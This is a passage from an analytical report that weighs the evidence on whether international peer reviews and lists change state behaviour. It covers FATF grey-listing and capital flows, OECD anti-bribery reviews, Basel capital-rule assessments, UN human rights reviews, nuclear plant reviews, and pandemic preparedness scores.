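Comparing the same country before and after its listing removes part of this problem, but banks can often see a listing coming because the evaluation and the observation period together usually take more than two years. If banks withdraw before the FATF publishes the list, the comparison will miss much of the effect. But an early withdrawal may also have nothing to do with the FATF. A bank might leave because of a corruption scandal that also contributed to the poor evaluation.

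The units can also mislead, because the two most detailed studies express lost capital as a share of quarterly GDP. If a country produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, and capital inflows fall by $1 billion in one quarter, the loss is 4 per cent of quarterly GDP but only 1 per cent of annual GDP. If inflows stay that low for a whole year, the loss is 4 per cent of annual GDP. GDP itself does not necessarily fall by that amount in either case, because a drop in capital inflows means that foreigners are lending or investing less, which may or may not reduce output later.

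### The IMF estimate

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), gives a much-quoted estimate that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP around a listing. The paper used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017, mostly on emerging and developing countries. Its main model covered 81 countries, 28 of which the FATF had listed.

Kida and Paetzold's hardest problem was deciding which other influences on capital flows to control for. These include interest rates, growth, credit ratings and commodity prices, and a researcher who picks the controls by hand can, even unintentionally, pick those that produce a striking result. Their study started with 37 basic variables. After adding squares, growth rates and combinations, they had 2,842 candidates, far too many for an ordinary regression.

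They chose among them with lasso, a machine-learning method that fits a regression while penalising complexity. For outcomes y, candidate variables x and coefficients β, it minimises

(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ′β)² + λ Σ|βⱼ|

The left-hand term is the average squared error of the predictions. The right-hand term is a charge for every coefficient that is not zero, so the method drops variables that add little. A larger λ means that fewer survive. Kida and Paetzold applied it in three steps:

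1. They used lasso to find the variables that best predict capital inflows, leaving the listing out.
2. They used lasso again to find the variables that best predict whether a country is on the list.
3. They ran an ordinary regression of inflows on the listing, with every variable chosen in either step as a control.

The second selection is meant to keep variables that strongly predict listing but only modestly predict inflows. The first selection might drop such a variable, and the final regression's estimate of the effect of listing would then include that variable's effect.

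The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average fall is 4.6 to 10.5 per cent of quarterly GDP. Falls in individual countries could vary much more, so the interval does not support the paper's claim that most listed countries suffer a fall within that range. The estimate also depends on how many quarters around the listing are included. It is 4.8 per cent with one quarter on each side and 8.2 per cent with four; the headline figure uses three.

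Only about 0.7 per cent of the observations were listings. To check whether this mattered, Kida and Paetzold generated artificial listings similar to the real ones, removed some of the other observations, or did both. The estimates stayed between 6.3 and 7.5 per cent, which suggests that the small share of listings did not distort them, but artificial listings add no information about real countries. A more serious weakness is that all the domestic controls used the previous year's data. If a country's economy had deteriorated in the months before its listing, the estimates could include the resulting loss of capital as an effect of the FATF listing.

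The figure is also very large. Only a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in the data had a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. It seems to describe a low point, because a separate analysis in the same paper shows inflows dropping sharply at listing and then recovering.

### The Inter-American Development Bank estimate

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to deal with anticipation directly. They studied 86 countries, 45 of them listed by the FATF, from 2000 to 2024. They measured the average change in flows over a few quarters on both sides of a listing, which includes early withdrawals, and separately measured the jump at publication.

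To estimate the average effect, they chose controls with lasso and then repeated the exercise with random forests, which can capture more complicated relationships. In the fullest lasso models, capital inflows fell by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP and banking inflows by 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. With random forests, the falls were 2.3 and 1.8 per cent respectively. Capital outflows rose by about 1.8 per cent with either method.

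The study fitted one trend to inflows in the quarters just before publication and another to those in the quarters just after, then measured the gap between the two at the quarter of publication. Capital inflows dropped by about 1.4 per cent of quarterly GDP and banking inflows by about 1.3 per cent. Both drops were larger, at about 1.6 per cent, when the study used the date of the first public announcement instead. This suggests that some banks and investors move early, while others wait for the official list because their compliance software changes a country's risk category only then.

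This design is valid only if flows would have continued smoothly without the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui tested this by reassigning the listings to other FATF publication dates 500 times, and the false dates produced jumps close to zero. Inflows also rose when countries left the list, recovering 40 to 70 per cent of the earlier drop. These are good checks against a coincidence with the FATF's calendar, but they do less to rule out events in the listed country, such as a credit downgrade in the same quarter.

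The average effect on inflows was not statistically significant in the simplest models, which adjusted only for lasting differences between countries and for conditions in each quarter. It became significant in models with further controls, notably US interest rates. This is puzzling because US rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so the adjustment for each quarter should already have accounted for them. Countries with missing data may have dropped out as controls were added, which would change the comparison.

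This paper and the IMF's both use quarterly GDP, so their results are in the same units, and the newer estimate is roughly a third of the older one. The mix of rich and poor countries does not explain the gap, because Lagarda and Verastegui found a drop in capital inflows of only about 2.5 per cent for emerging and developing countries alone. Their annual figures for banking and capital inflows, roughly 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of GDP, are about a quarter of the quarterly figures, so they seem to divide one quarter's loss by a year's output. A loss that lasted all year would be larger.

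The effect was stronger in countries more open to trade and foreign capital, and about twice as large in emerging and developing countries as in advanced ones. Neither the United States nor China has ever been on the list, so none of these estimates shows what a listing would cost an economy of that size.

### Studies that find little or nothing

Much of the earlier research shows weaker effects. Kida and Paetzold's review includes a study of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007, in which Robert Kudrle found that listing had no systematic effect on bank flows. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramaki counted cross-border payment messages between 2004 and 2014. They found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from the rest of the world, but found no consistent change in the number those countries sent.

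The strongest earlier support for market enforcement came from Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, which used data from 2010 to 2015 and found that listing reduced what a country's banks owed to foreign lenders by about 15 per cent. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the analysis and found that missing data had cut the number of listed countries in the analysis from 47 to ten. Dropping the control variables barely changed the result for those ten, so they left the controls out and restored the missing countries. The estimated reduction shrank to less than 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

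They then extended the data to listings up to 2020 and used a newer method, designed for programmes that countries enter at different times. They found no significant effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. This is a fair reason to distrust the 15 per cent figure, but it does not show that the effect is zero. For quarterly bank lending, their confidence interval runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, which includes Morse's estimate. The method also counts countries as listed even after they leave the list, which most do within a few years.

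Case-Ruchala and Nance also interviewed people who help banks check their customers. Banks consult dozens or hundreds of lists, and many buy detailed information about individual clients, so a verdict on a whole country adds little. Thirteen large banks designed a standard questionnaire for vetting other banks, and none of its 107 questions is about the FATF's lists. Morse reached the opposite conclusion in her earlier doctoral research, which included interviews with 15 people in finance. Neither set of interviews is large enough to establish what banks around the world do.

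In the La Trobe University study *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting*, Morris, Howell and de Koker (2021) suggest that the effect of listing has changed over time. Using annual World Bank data on 173 countries from 2000 to 2019, they found that listing was associated with worse results on several economic measures, particularly between 2008 and 2015. From 2016, some of the associations were positive, such as the one with stock market value.

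Morris and colleagues suggest that the list itself had become less alarming. From February 2016 the grey list included only countries that had agreed to a plan, and in October 2019 the FATF began to state explicitly that it was not asking for enhanced due diligence on them. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) still describes them as actively working with the FATF, which might encourage investors. But Morris and colleagues stress that they found correlations, not proof of cause. They also tested many indicators over three periods and with different delays, so some of those tests would give significant results by chance.

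| Study | Data | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 39 countries, ten of them listed, 2010–15, quarterly | Regression with economic controls | Debts to foreign lenders about 15 per cent lower | Missing data excluded most listed countries |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 47 listed and 88 unlisted countries in the rerun, then listings to 2020 | Rerun of Morse's model, then a newer method | No significant effect | Too imprecise to rule out a large effect |
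| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, 28 of them listed, 2000–17, quarterly | Regression with controls chosen by lasso | Capital inflows down 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP | Few listings, and domestic controls a year out of date |
| Morris and colleagues | 173 countries, 2000–19, annual | Regression for three separate periods | Mostly negative in 2008–15, mixed from 2016 | Correlations only |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 45 of them listed, 2000–24, quarterly | Machine-learning controls, and a comparison around publication | Banking and capital inflows down 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP | Averages depend on the controls |

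The studies disagree partly because of their data. An annual average can hide a fall that lasts two quarters, and a total that includes old loans can hide a fall in new lending. The studies also define listing differently. Some include the FATF's first list, from 2000 to 2006, when the FATF hinted that listed countries might be isolated economically. Since 2016 the EU has had its own list, to which it adds most grey-listed countries, so the effects of the two lists are hard to separate.

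Listing has probably reduced inflows to some small and medium-sized open economies, at least for a few quarters. An average loss of 1 to 3 per cent of quarterly GDP is more plausible than 7.6 per cent, though much of the support for the lower range comes from a single recent paper. The evidence does not show that a listed country is certain to suffer such a loss.

### From listing to new laws

The evidence that listing leads to legislation is stronger. Morse studied how soon countries made terrorist financing a crime. She modeled whether, among countries still without an adequate law, those on the list were more likely to pass one in the next period. This avoids comparing listed countries with others that had passed adequate laws years earlier. Listing significantly increased the number of states with such laws. In the talk about her book, Morse said policy in this field had changed unusually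 fast.

This does not show that lost money caused the reforms. Deadlines, technical help or embarrassment at home could also speed up a bill. Morris and colleagues add that a government may have been planning to act against crime anyway.

Countries may change their rules more often because they fear a loss than because they have suffered one. Morris and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Jason Sharman on seven jurisdictions that changed their rules under pressure from international lists. St Kitts and Nevis, Vanuatu and the Cook Islands did so after economic damage that they attributed to a listing. Austria, the Cayman Islands, the Isle of Man and Mauritius did so because they expected such damage. Governments have also warned about the economy to weaken domestic opposition to new laws, and business groups have given the same warnings to press governments to comply.

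Case-Ruchala and Nance call this a "rational myth". Officials believe that markets will punish a listed country, so they act, and their actions make the belief look justified. This would explain how a list could change laws without moving much capital. If the idea is right, the list's power is somewhat fragile, because a few prominent countries could weaken the belief by ignoring a listing without visible harm.

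Comparing listed and unlisted countries may understate the effect of the threat of listing. A country that passes its laws during the observation period may never be listed, and would then count as an unlisted country that reformed without pressure. South Africa was listed, but it had passed its two acts about two months earlier, in December 2022.

Most countries eventually get off the list. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries ever listed by June 2025. Mongolia left in 2020 after a year, and the Philippines left in 2025 after more than three and a half years. Syria and Yemen have been on the list since 2010. The FATF accepted years ago that both had largely carried out their original plans, but war prevented the visits needed to confirm it.

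About 30 countries have been on a FATF list more than once since 2000, according to dates that Lagarda and Verastegui compiled. Myanmar, Nigeria, Panama and the Philippines have each been listed three times. Some countries probably returned because their governments let reforms lapse or never applied them properly. Others returned because the FATF's test became harder. Kida and Paetzold point out that a country could leave the early lists by changing its laws and then return after the FATF started grading effectiveness.

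So listing, or the prospect of it, very probably makes governments pass laws sooner, but it is unknown how much of that effect is due to a real financial loss.

### From new laws to less money laundering

New laws can reduce money laundering only if firms follow them. To test whether they do, Sharman, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson posed as would-be customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world to ask for help setting up anonymous companies. *Global Shell Games* (2014) reports that nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in well-known tax havens were stricter than firms in the United States. The havens had been under international pressure for years, so the result gives some support to the idea that pressure changes firms' behavior. But it also suggests that criminals could take their business to a large country that the FATF has never listed.

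Checks on customers are meant to reduce money laundering, but nobody has a reliable annual measure of how much money criminals launder in each country. Convictions and confiscated assets are poor substitutes, because they can rise when the police improve or when there is more crime to find. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime roughly estimated that $1.6 trillion, or 2.7 per cent of world GDP, was laundered worldwide in 2009, and thought that authorities seized well under 1 per cent of criminal proceeds. A single, highly uncertain global figure cannot show whether laundering fell in Panama after the country was listed.

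Terrorism is easier to count. Insight Threat Intelligence reports preliminary results from a doctoral thesis that compared listings with the number of attacks and casualties. Three years after a listing, terrorism was still increasing in the listed countries, and the association was statistically significant in seven of eight models. This does not mean that the lists failed or made matters worse, because a country with a growing terrorist threat may be more likely to be listed in the first place. Wars and political conflict also affect the number of attacks far more than bank regulation can.

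The studies of capital flows do not help much here either. Lagarda and Verastegui write that their data cannot separate lawful transactions from criminal ones, and that some of the lost inflows must have been lawful. Money may also have moved to informal transfer services or cryptocurrencies, which their data do not cover. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unexplained items in the balance of payments around a listing, which they took to mean that some money had moved to informal channels. The rise was too small to account for most of the drop in inflows. But if criminals switched to these channels more readily than ordinary businesses did, a listing could reduce recorded flows without reducing laundering, and the laundering would be harder for the police to trace.

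## Do peer reviews without a penalty change anything?

The best evidence that peer review can change behaviour without a public list comes from foreign companies in Vietnam. In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, Jensen and Malesky (2017) examined whether these companies bribed Vietnamese officials less once the OECD Working Group on Bribery started checking how its members enforced their laws. The Working Group did this in its Phase 3 reviews, which ran from 2010 to 2015 on a timetable members knew in advance. Earlier phases dealt mostly with legislation, so a company had little reason to fear that its own conduct would appear in a report.

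### Bribery in Vietnam

Companies rarely admit to bribery, and they become more guarded when prosecution becomes more likely. Before Phase 3, about 26 per cent of firms from convention countries declined to answer a direct survey question about unofficial payments, compared with 33 per cent afterwards. An ordinary survey could therefore have shown less bribery just because more of the guilty firms didn't answer.

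Jensen and Malesky got around this with a list experiment, which hides each firm's answer. They randomly divided firms into two groups. One group received a list of three harmless things a firm might do when registering a business, such as hiring a local law firm. The other received the same list plus a fourth item, paying an informal charge to speed up the process. Each firm reported only how many of the things it had done.

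Suppose ten firms with the short list report 15 activities in total, and ten firms with the long list report 18. If the groups are otherwise alike, the three extra activities are bribes, so about 30 per cent of firms paid one, but nobody can tell which firms did. A firm that reported all four activities would reveal that it had paid a bribe, but few firms answered near the maximum. With only 20 firms, the difference could easily be chance, but the real survey had thousands. Firms reported an average of 1.629 activities with the short list and 1.882 with the long list, so about 25 per cent paid a bribe when they registered.

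A firm normally registers once, so its year of entry shows roughly when it would have paid. Jensen and Malesky could therefore compare firms that arrived before and after the start of Phase 3:

| Firm's home country | Estimated share paying bribes, entry before 2010 | Entry from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Party to the OECD convention | 30 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Not a party | 21 per cent | 27 per cent |

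Bribery fell by eight points in one group and rose by about six in the other, a relative improvement of 14 points. After adjusting for industry, survey year and firm type, Jensen and Malesky estimate a relative improvement of 19.3 points. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 34 points, so the direction is much more certain than the size.

Most of the 19.3 points come from the comparison group, firms from countries outside the convention, whose bribery rose by 14.4 points in the adjusted model. Bribery by firms from member countries fell by only about five. The 19.3-point estimate is right only if bribery by members' firms would otherwise have risen just as fast. This is plausible, since Vietnam had recently joined the WTO and there was more business to win, but nobody can check it.

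Bribery fell by about eight points among firms from countries that had investigated or punished at least one foreign briber in the previous year, and stayed level among firms from countries that had done neither. Jensen and Malesky attribute the second group's restraint to reputation, because a company named in a report might lose partners or licences in other member countries. They found that Japanese and South Korean firms improved by 21 points relative to Taiwanese and Singaporean ones, although Japan and South Korea enforced the convention weakly. The evidence for a reputational effect is weaker than the evidence for an effect of enforcement, however, because the relative improvement among firms from non-enforcing countries was not statistically significant in the adjusted model for all countries.

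The reviews seem to have worked best where prosecutors backed them. Members opened 150 foreign bribery investigations in the four years after the Phase 3 timetable appeared, up from 80 in the four years before, but a handful of countries accounted for most of this activity. The United States was one of them, and its retreat from such cases since 2025 may have weakened the effect that Jensen and Malesky measured.

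There are other reasons for caution. The list treated hiring a law firm as harmless, so firms that switched to bribing through intermediaries would look as if they had stopped bribing. Firms that relied on bribes may also have stayed out of Vietnam, which would improve the average without changing any firm's conduct. The survey could not show whether kickbacks on government contracts fell, because it had no answers about them from before Phase 3.

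The convention may have caused part of the rise in bribery among other firms. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) call this "regulatory leakage", in which a rule reduces bad conduct among those it covers and increases it among their competitors. According to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*, the increase was large enough to offset the reduction. The simple averages suggest that the increase offset most of the reduction, but not all of it. About 59 per cent of foreign investors in Vietnam came from convention countries, and if that share was the same in both periods, bribery among all foreign firms fell only from about 26 to 24 per cent. In a summary for general readers, Jensen and Malesky leave open how the convention affected global bribery.

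### Basel: a thousand corrections and a few exceptions

The Basel Committee's reviews have a good record on the narrower task of getting members to align their written rules with the standard. The Committee reviewed every member's capital rules between 2012 and 2016, according to the *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, reported that assessors found more than 1,000 deviations and that members corrected most of them during the assessments.

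These corrections are hard to explain without the reviews. Regulators had already written the rules and presumably thought them adequate, but they changed particular provisions in the months when foreign assessors were asking about them. Still, a count of deviations gives a badly translated definition the same weight as a large loophole. The reviews also helped the Committee by revealing ambiguities in some of its own standards, as ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50* notes.

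The European Union deviated from the Basel standards deliberately. In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, even though 12 of the 14 parts of its rules earned one of the top two grades. The worst problem concerned derivatives, which are contracts that companies use to protect themselves against changes in prices or interest rates. The Basel standards require a bank to hold capital in case the other party's credit deteriorates, but the EU had exempted banks' contracts with many companies, pension funds and governments. It also let banks hold about 24 per cent less capital against loans to small businesses.

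The EU kept both policies despite the poor grade from Basel. A 2019 law extended the small-business discount to larger loans and added a discount for infrastructure projects. The rules that have applied since January 2025 still contain the discounts and the derivatives exemption. European lawmakers had chosen these provisions to protect lending and to keep hedging cheap for companies. The EU suffered no obvious market penalty, as one would expect for an economy of its size.

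How easily the rules could be changed probably also mattered. A supervisor can often correct its own regulation within months, but the EU's exceptions were in legislation negotiated by the European Parliament and national governments. Those institutions have since rewritten it twice, so lack of time is no longer a good explanation.

Progress is harder to judge once a review has ended. According to ISLA's *Basel Committee Publishes Follow-Up Reports*, the assessed authorities themselves wrote the Committee's reports on what members had done by the end of 2018. These reports can show which laws changed, but a fresh review would be stronger evidence of whether the changes were sufficient.

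### Human rights: accepted advice and the selection problem

UPR Info calculated in 2014 that, two and a half years after their Universal Periodic Reviews, governments had fully or partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted, compared with 19 per cent of the others. This difference does not by itself show that accepting a recommendation in public pushes a government to act.

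But governments choose which recommendations to accept, and they have good reason to accept those they already meant to follow. This selection could explain the whole difference. Suppose a government receives 100 recommendations, 41 of which it would have carried out without any review. It accepts 75, including 36 of those 41, and later carries out all 41 and none of the others. It has then acted on 48 per cent of the accepted recommendations and 20 per cent of the rest, almost exactly UPR Info's result, although the review had no effect.

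Researchers cannot use an implementation rate to tell a useful review from a useless one, as these invented numbers show, though the real reviews may still be useful. Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, similarly criticizes UPR Info's studies for not accounting for other possible causes of a reform. Because the UN drew lots to decide the order of reviews, a better test would compare countries that happened to go early with similar countries still waiting their turn. Some of the waiting countries might start reforms in anticipation, however.

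Acceptance rates fit the idea that governments mostly agree to what is easy. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions. Governments accepted 96 per cent of those that praised them or asked for very little, such as sharing good practices. They accepted 84 per cent of general requests for action and 56 per cent of requests for a specific change in behaviour. Among the most demanding recommendations, governments were about 16 percentage points more likely than the baseline to accept those on women, children and trafficking, and about 12 points less likely to accept those on migration.

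Terman and Voeten were mainly interested in political ties. They measured how close two governments were by their votes in the UN General Assembly, and also looked at alliances, aid and arms sales. Governments generally went easier on their friends. In 2008, less than three years before an uprising drove out Tunisia's president, more than 50 of the 64 countries that spoke at Tunisia's review congratulated it on its human rights record. Japan, a donor, called it a model of democracy.

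Governments were more likely to accept criticism when it came from friends. When the reviewing government's UN voting was one standard deviation closer to that of the country under review, the country was six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation on the same kind of subject and of similar severity. The difference was eight points for the most demanding recommendations. Countries were also about five points more likely to accept recommendations from governments that sold them arms.

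Terman and Voeten argue that a government can dismiss an enemy's criticism as hostility, but a friend's criticism is a warning that the relationship could suffer. A diplomat told Carraro that rejecting a recommendation is difficult because it appears beside the name of the country that made it. This gives some support to a system that otherwise looks too partisan to work, since the few governments that can influence an abusive government are often its allies.

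A less flattering explanation is that friends may know what a government is ready to concede and ask for that. Terman and Voeten adjusted for severity, but their scale had only three levels, so a friendly request for a specific change could still be easier to meet than a hostile one. They also acknowledge that they did not measure effects on human rights. One of Carraro's interviewees said that North Korea accepted no recommendations in its first review and more than 100 in its second, and called this huge progress. Agreeing to discuss human rights may be progress for a closed state, but it is a much smaller step than releasing prisoners.

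Terman has since become more pessimistic about public criticism in general. She argues in *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, a University of Chicago interview about her later book, that governments shame others most often where shaming is least likely to work, and that shaming can make abuses worse.

### Nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has the most impressive trend, though perhaps the weakest evidence of what caused it. American reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000, and unplanned shutdowns became much rarer. These were the first two decades of reviews by INPO, the industry's own body. The reviews probably helped, given Rees's account of how chief executives reacted to their grades.

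The effect of INPO's reviews is hard to isolate because INPO reviewed every American plant, leaving no unreviewed plants for comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience. Later, many plants passed to larger companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that deregulation and consolidation raised reactors' output by about 10 per cent. INPO's ratings are also confidential, so researchers cannot easily check whether plants improved after a bad one.

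Electricity output is a poor measure of a nuclear plant's safety. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel while the plant was generating electricity.

WANO's record is even harder to assess because its members also differ in reactor design and wealth. The nuclear industry's evidence that confidential peer review works comes mostly from Rees's history and the testimony of people in the industry. It deserves some weight, but we cannot tell from it how much safer the reviews made any plant.

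### What officials say they gain

Officials who take part in reviews can describe effects that do not appear in statistics. Jongen (2018), in *The authority of peer reviews among states*, surveyed 272 people involved in three anti-corruption reviews and interviewed 45. The reviews were those of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN. Respondents rated how well each one achieved various aims on a scale from 1 to 4:

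| Aim | OECD | Council of Europe | UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from other governments | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Public pressure | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| Learning | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.91 |
| An accurate picture of performance | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |

The differences in pressure make sense given the rules. In the UN review, visits are optional, the country under review can block its report, and the other members never debate it. One official said meetings consisted of countries reading out statements. *Fears of peers?* (Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen, 2019) reached a similar conclusion about five reviews. Institutional features and participants' willingness to accept pressure explained how much pressure participants felt, but the policy area and the host organisation did not.

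Learning, by contrast, scored almost the same everywhere. Officials valued seeing how colleagues abroad handled a problem and knowing whom to call about a case. A body can apparently provide these benefits without exerting much pressure, which is encouraging for a new body with few powers. However, the ratings come from people who spend their working time on reviews and may want to believe that it is well spent. They also measure opinions about usefulness, not changes in policy.

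In Carraro's survey and 40 interviews on human rights, by contrast, most respondents thought the Universal Periodic Review put substantial pressure on governments, but only half thought it gave a largely accurate picture. They rated the UN's treaty bodies, which are committees of independent experts, higher for accuracy and learning but lower for pressure. One interviewee suggested removing the country names from the Universal Periodic Review's reports on Finland and China and asking readers which country respected human rights more. The interviewee expected readers to answer wrongly from those reports but correctly from the experts' reports.

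Carraro's interviewees agreed that reform ultimately depends on a government's willingness. A recommendation can still help people inside a country who already want change. One interviewee credited the UN Human Rights Committee with Angola's law on violence against women, which followed soon after a recommendation from the Committee. Another said that the UN's committee on torture raised the case of a former Chicago police commander in 2006, and that he was then investigated and convicted. Local lawyers and journalists had already pursued that case for many years. The committee gave them an authoritative document to cite, but it is impossible to calculate how much this contributed to the outcome.

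Britain's experience with the OECD shows both the uses and the limits of peer review without a penalty. In December 2006 British prosecutors dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems and its dealings with Saudi Arabia, after the Saudis threatened to end cooperation against terrorism. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery criticised the decision and pressed Britain to replace its outdated bribery laws. Britain never reopened the investigation, but Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010, and supporters of the OECD process credit the Group with helping to build support for it. In Jensen and Malesky's survey, the estimated share of British firms paying bribes to register in Vietnam fell from 45 per cent before 2010 to 24 per cent afterwards.

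## When do reviews measure the wrong thing or treat countries unequally?

A review that pushes governments to raise their grades is useful only if better grades are associated with better results. Researchers can seldom check this, but they had a chance to during COVID-19 because many countries had received scores for health preparedness shortly before the virus arrived.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

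Some of these scores came from the WHO's Joint External Evaluation, the voluntary review that Tonga later requested. Others came from the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published in October 2019. The index is a ranking by outsiders, not a peer review, and covers 195 countries using 140 questions. The two sets of scores were closely correlated, at 0.82 out of a maximum of 1.

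Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested whether high-scoring countries found their first Covid-19 case sooner and had fewer deaths. The scores predicted neither well. How soon a country found its first case depended mainly on how many infected travellers it was likely to receive from China. High-scoring countries tended to report slightly more deaths per million. After adjusting for other factors, each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths by July 2020, while neither score had a clear effect. The United States ranked first in the index, with 83.5 points out of 100, but went on to report more deaths than any other country. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published comparisons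 concluded that the index had failed its first real test.

But a country with good laboratories and records also counts a larger share of its deaths. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 100 people per million and records 90 of the deaths, while a badly prepared one loses 150 per million and records 60. The first country's official death rate is 50 per cent higher, although its true rate is a third lower.

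A later analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, tried to correct for this while holding national income constant. A 10 per cent higher index score went with about 3 per cent more reported deaths 300 days after a country's first case, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Once the analysis added estimates of unrecorded deaths, a higher score went with 7 per cent fewer deaths. Correcting for age as well raised this to 10 per cent fewer, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 20 per cent. The association was stronger after 100 days, at 16 per cent fewer deaths, and stronger still for the part of the WHO evaluation that covers detecting outbreaks.

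The relationship between scores and death rates also changed during the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, those with higher scores had higher death rates at first. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 the countries with higher scores had clearly lower death rates.

So the early verdict was too harsh. The later results need some caution, because they depend on estimates of unrecorded deaths, and researchers chose the corrections after the raw figures had made the index look bad. The next pandemic will be a fairer test if researchers choose their method beforehand. Even if the 10 per cent figure is right, factors that neither score captures well could still matter a lot, such as whether a government acts on its experts' advice.

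Defenders of the WHO evaluation also say that COVID-19 was an unusual test. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* contrasts it with the much more common local epidemics of known diseases such as cholera. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, a study of 96 countries, found that the scores predicted little about COVID-19 but that higher scores were associated with lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Countries' wealth may explain part of that association. A WHO committee concluded that the International Health Regulations were largely sound but that countries had not carried them out well enough. This conclusion defends the regulations better than it defends the scores, because the scores are supposed to show whether countries have carried out the regulations.

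As Haider and colleagues acknowledge, WHO designed its scores to let a country track its own progress, not to compare countries. But a health minister who spends money to raise a score from 2 to 3 on an indicator still needs to know that the change will save lives.

### Laws passed for the assessor

The FATF has a different problem, since many governments improve the things that assessors can most easily see. Its separate grades for law and results make it possible to measure the gap. A stocktake by the FATF (2022) covered the 120 countries it and its regional bodies had evaluated since 2013:

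| Countries | Technical compliance: share of grades in the top two categories | Effectiveness: share of grades in the top two categories |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73 per cent | 14 per cent |
| All | 76 per cent | 21 per cent |

The gap is especially wide on company ownership. About half of the countries had adequate laws to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies, but only 9 per cent applied them effectively. The FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to legislation instead of focusing on results.

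The timing of national risk assessments is further evidence of this. These documents are supposed to guide a government's whole policy on money laundering. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two thirds had finished one within the year before the assessors' visit, and more than half were doing one for the first time. Governments that had only just identified their main risks had little time to address them before the visit.

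However, the table exaggerates the gap, because the FATF updated the technical grades whenever a country improved its laws after its evaluation but kept the effectiveness grades from the original visit. For example, Recommendation 1 requires countries to assess their risks. When assessors first graded the countries outside the FATF, 42 per cent had satisfactory laws on this, and follow-up reports later raised the figure to about 70 per cent. Only 19 per cent were effective on the matching outcome at the time of the visit, so more than half of the apparent gap of about 50 points came from comparing grades from different dates.

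The remaining gap is large, and some of it is unavoidable, since prosecutions under a new law take time. A country with new laws and few results may be improving, or it may have done only what was needed for the grade. The FATF can tell which only by reviewing the country again, and at the time of the stocktake it mostly checked the laws in its follow-up reviews.

### Banks and charities

Rules against financial crime can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Banks sometimes drop a whole class of customers because checking each one costs more than the business is worth, which is called de-risking. In 2013, a few months after US authorities made HSBC pay $1.9 billion for weak controls, Barclays moved to close the accounts of most of the money-transfer companies it served in Britain. One of them was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to support their families.

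This is predictable, because a bank earns little from a small charity or money-transfer firm. It may pay an enormous penalty if one of them is moving criminal money, but it isn't fined for turning away an honest customer. The FATF's assessments can strengthen this incentive because they give countries credit for punishing banks. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the new FATF evaluation of the United States highlighted TD Bank's case, in which the bank paid about $3.1 billion in penalties.

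The FATF has changed its texts in response. According to NGM's *About the FATF*, it revised Recommendation 1 in February 2025 to support financial inclusion. The U.S. Treasury's *FATF Completes Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations* (2024), published when the changes were still a proposal, said the aim was for countries to identify areas of lower risk and, where appropriate, let banks use simpler checks there. In its October 2026 statement on Myanmar, the FATF also asked that extra checks not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or remittances. These steps are sensible, but a bank that still expects a fine if it misses something has little reason to do fewer checks.

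Some governments have caused harm more deliberately. Recommendation 8 asks countries to stop terrorists from abusing non-profit organisations. Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2026) describes how governments misapplied it to target non-profits, and how early wording about the sector's vulnerability, which the FATF dropped in 2016, helped them do so. The FATF revised the Recommendation again in 2023, and it now asks governments to focus on the organisations at real risk, take account of charities' existing controls, and avoid disrupting legitimate work.

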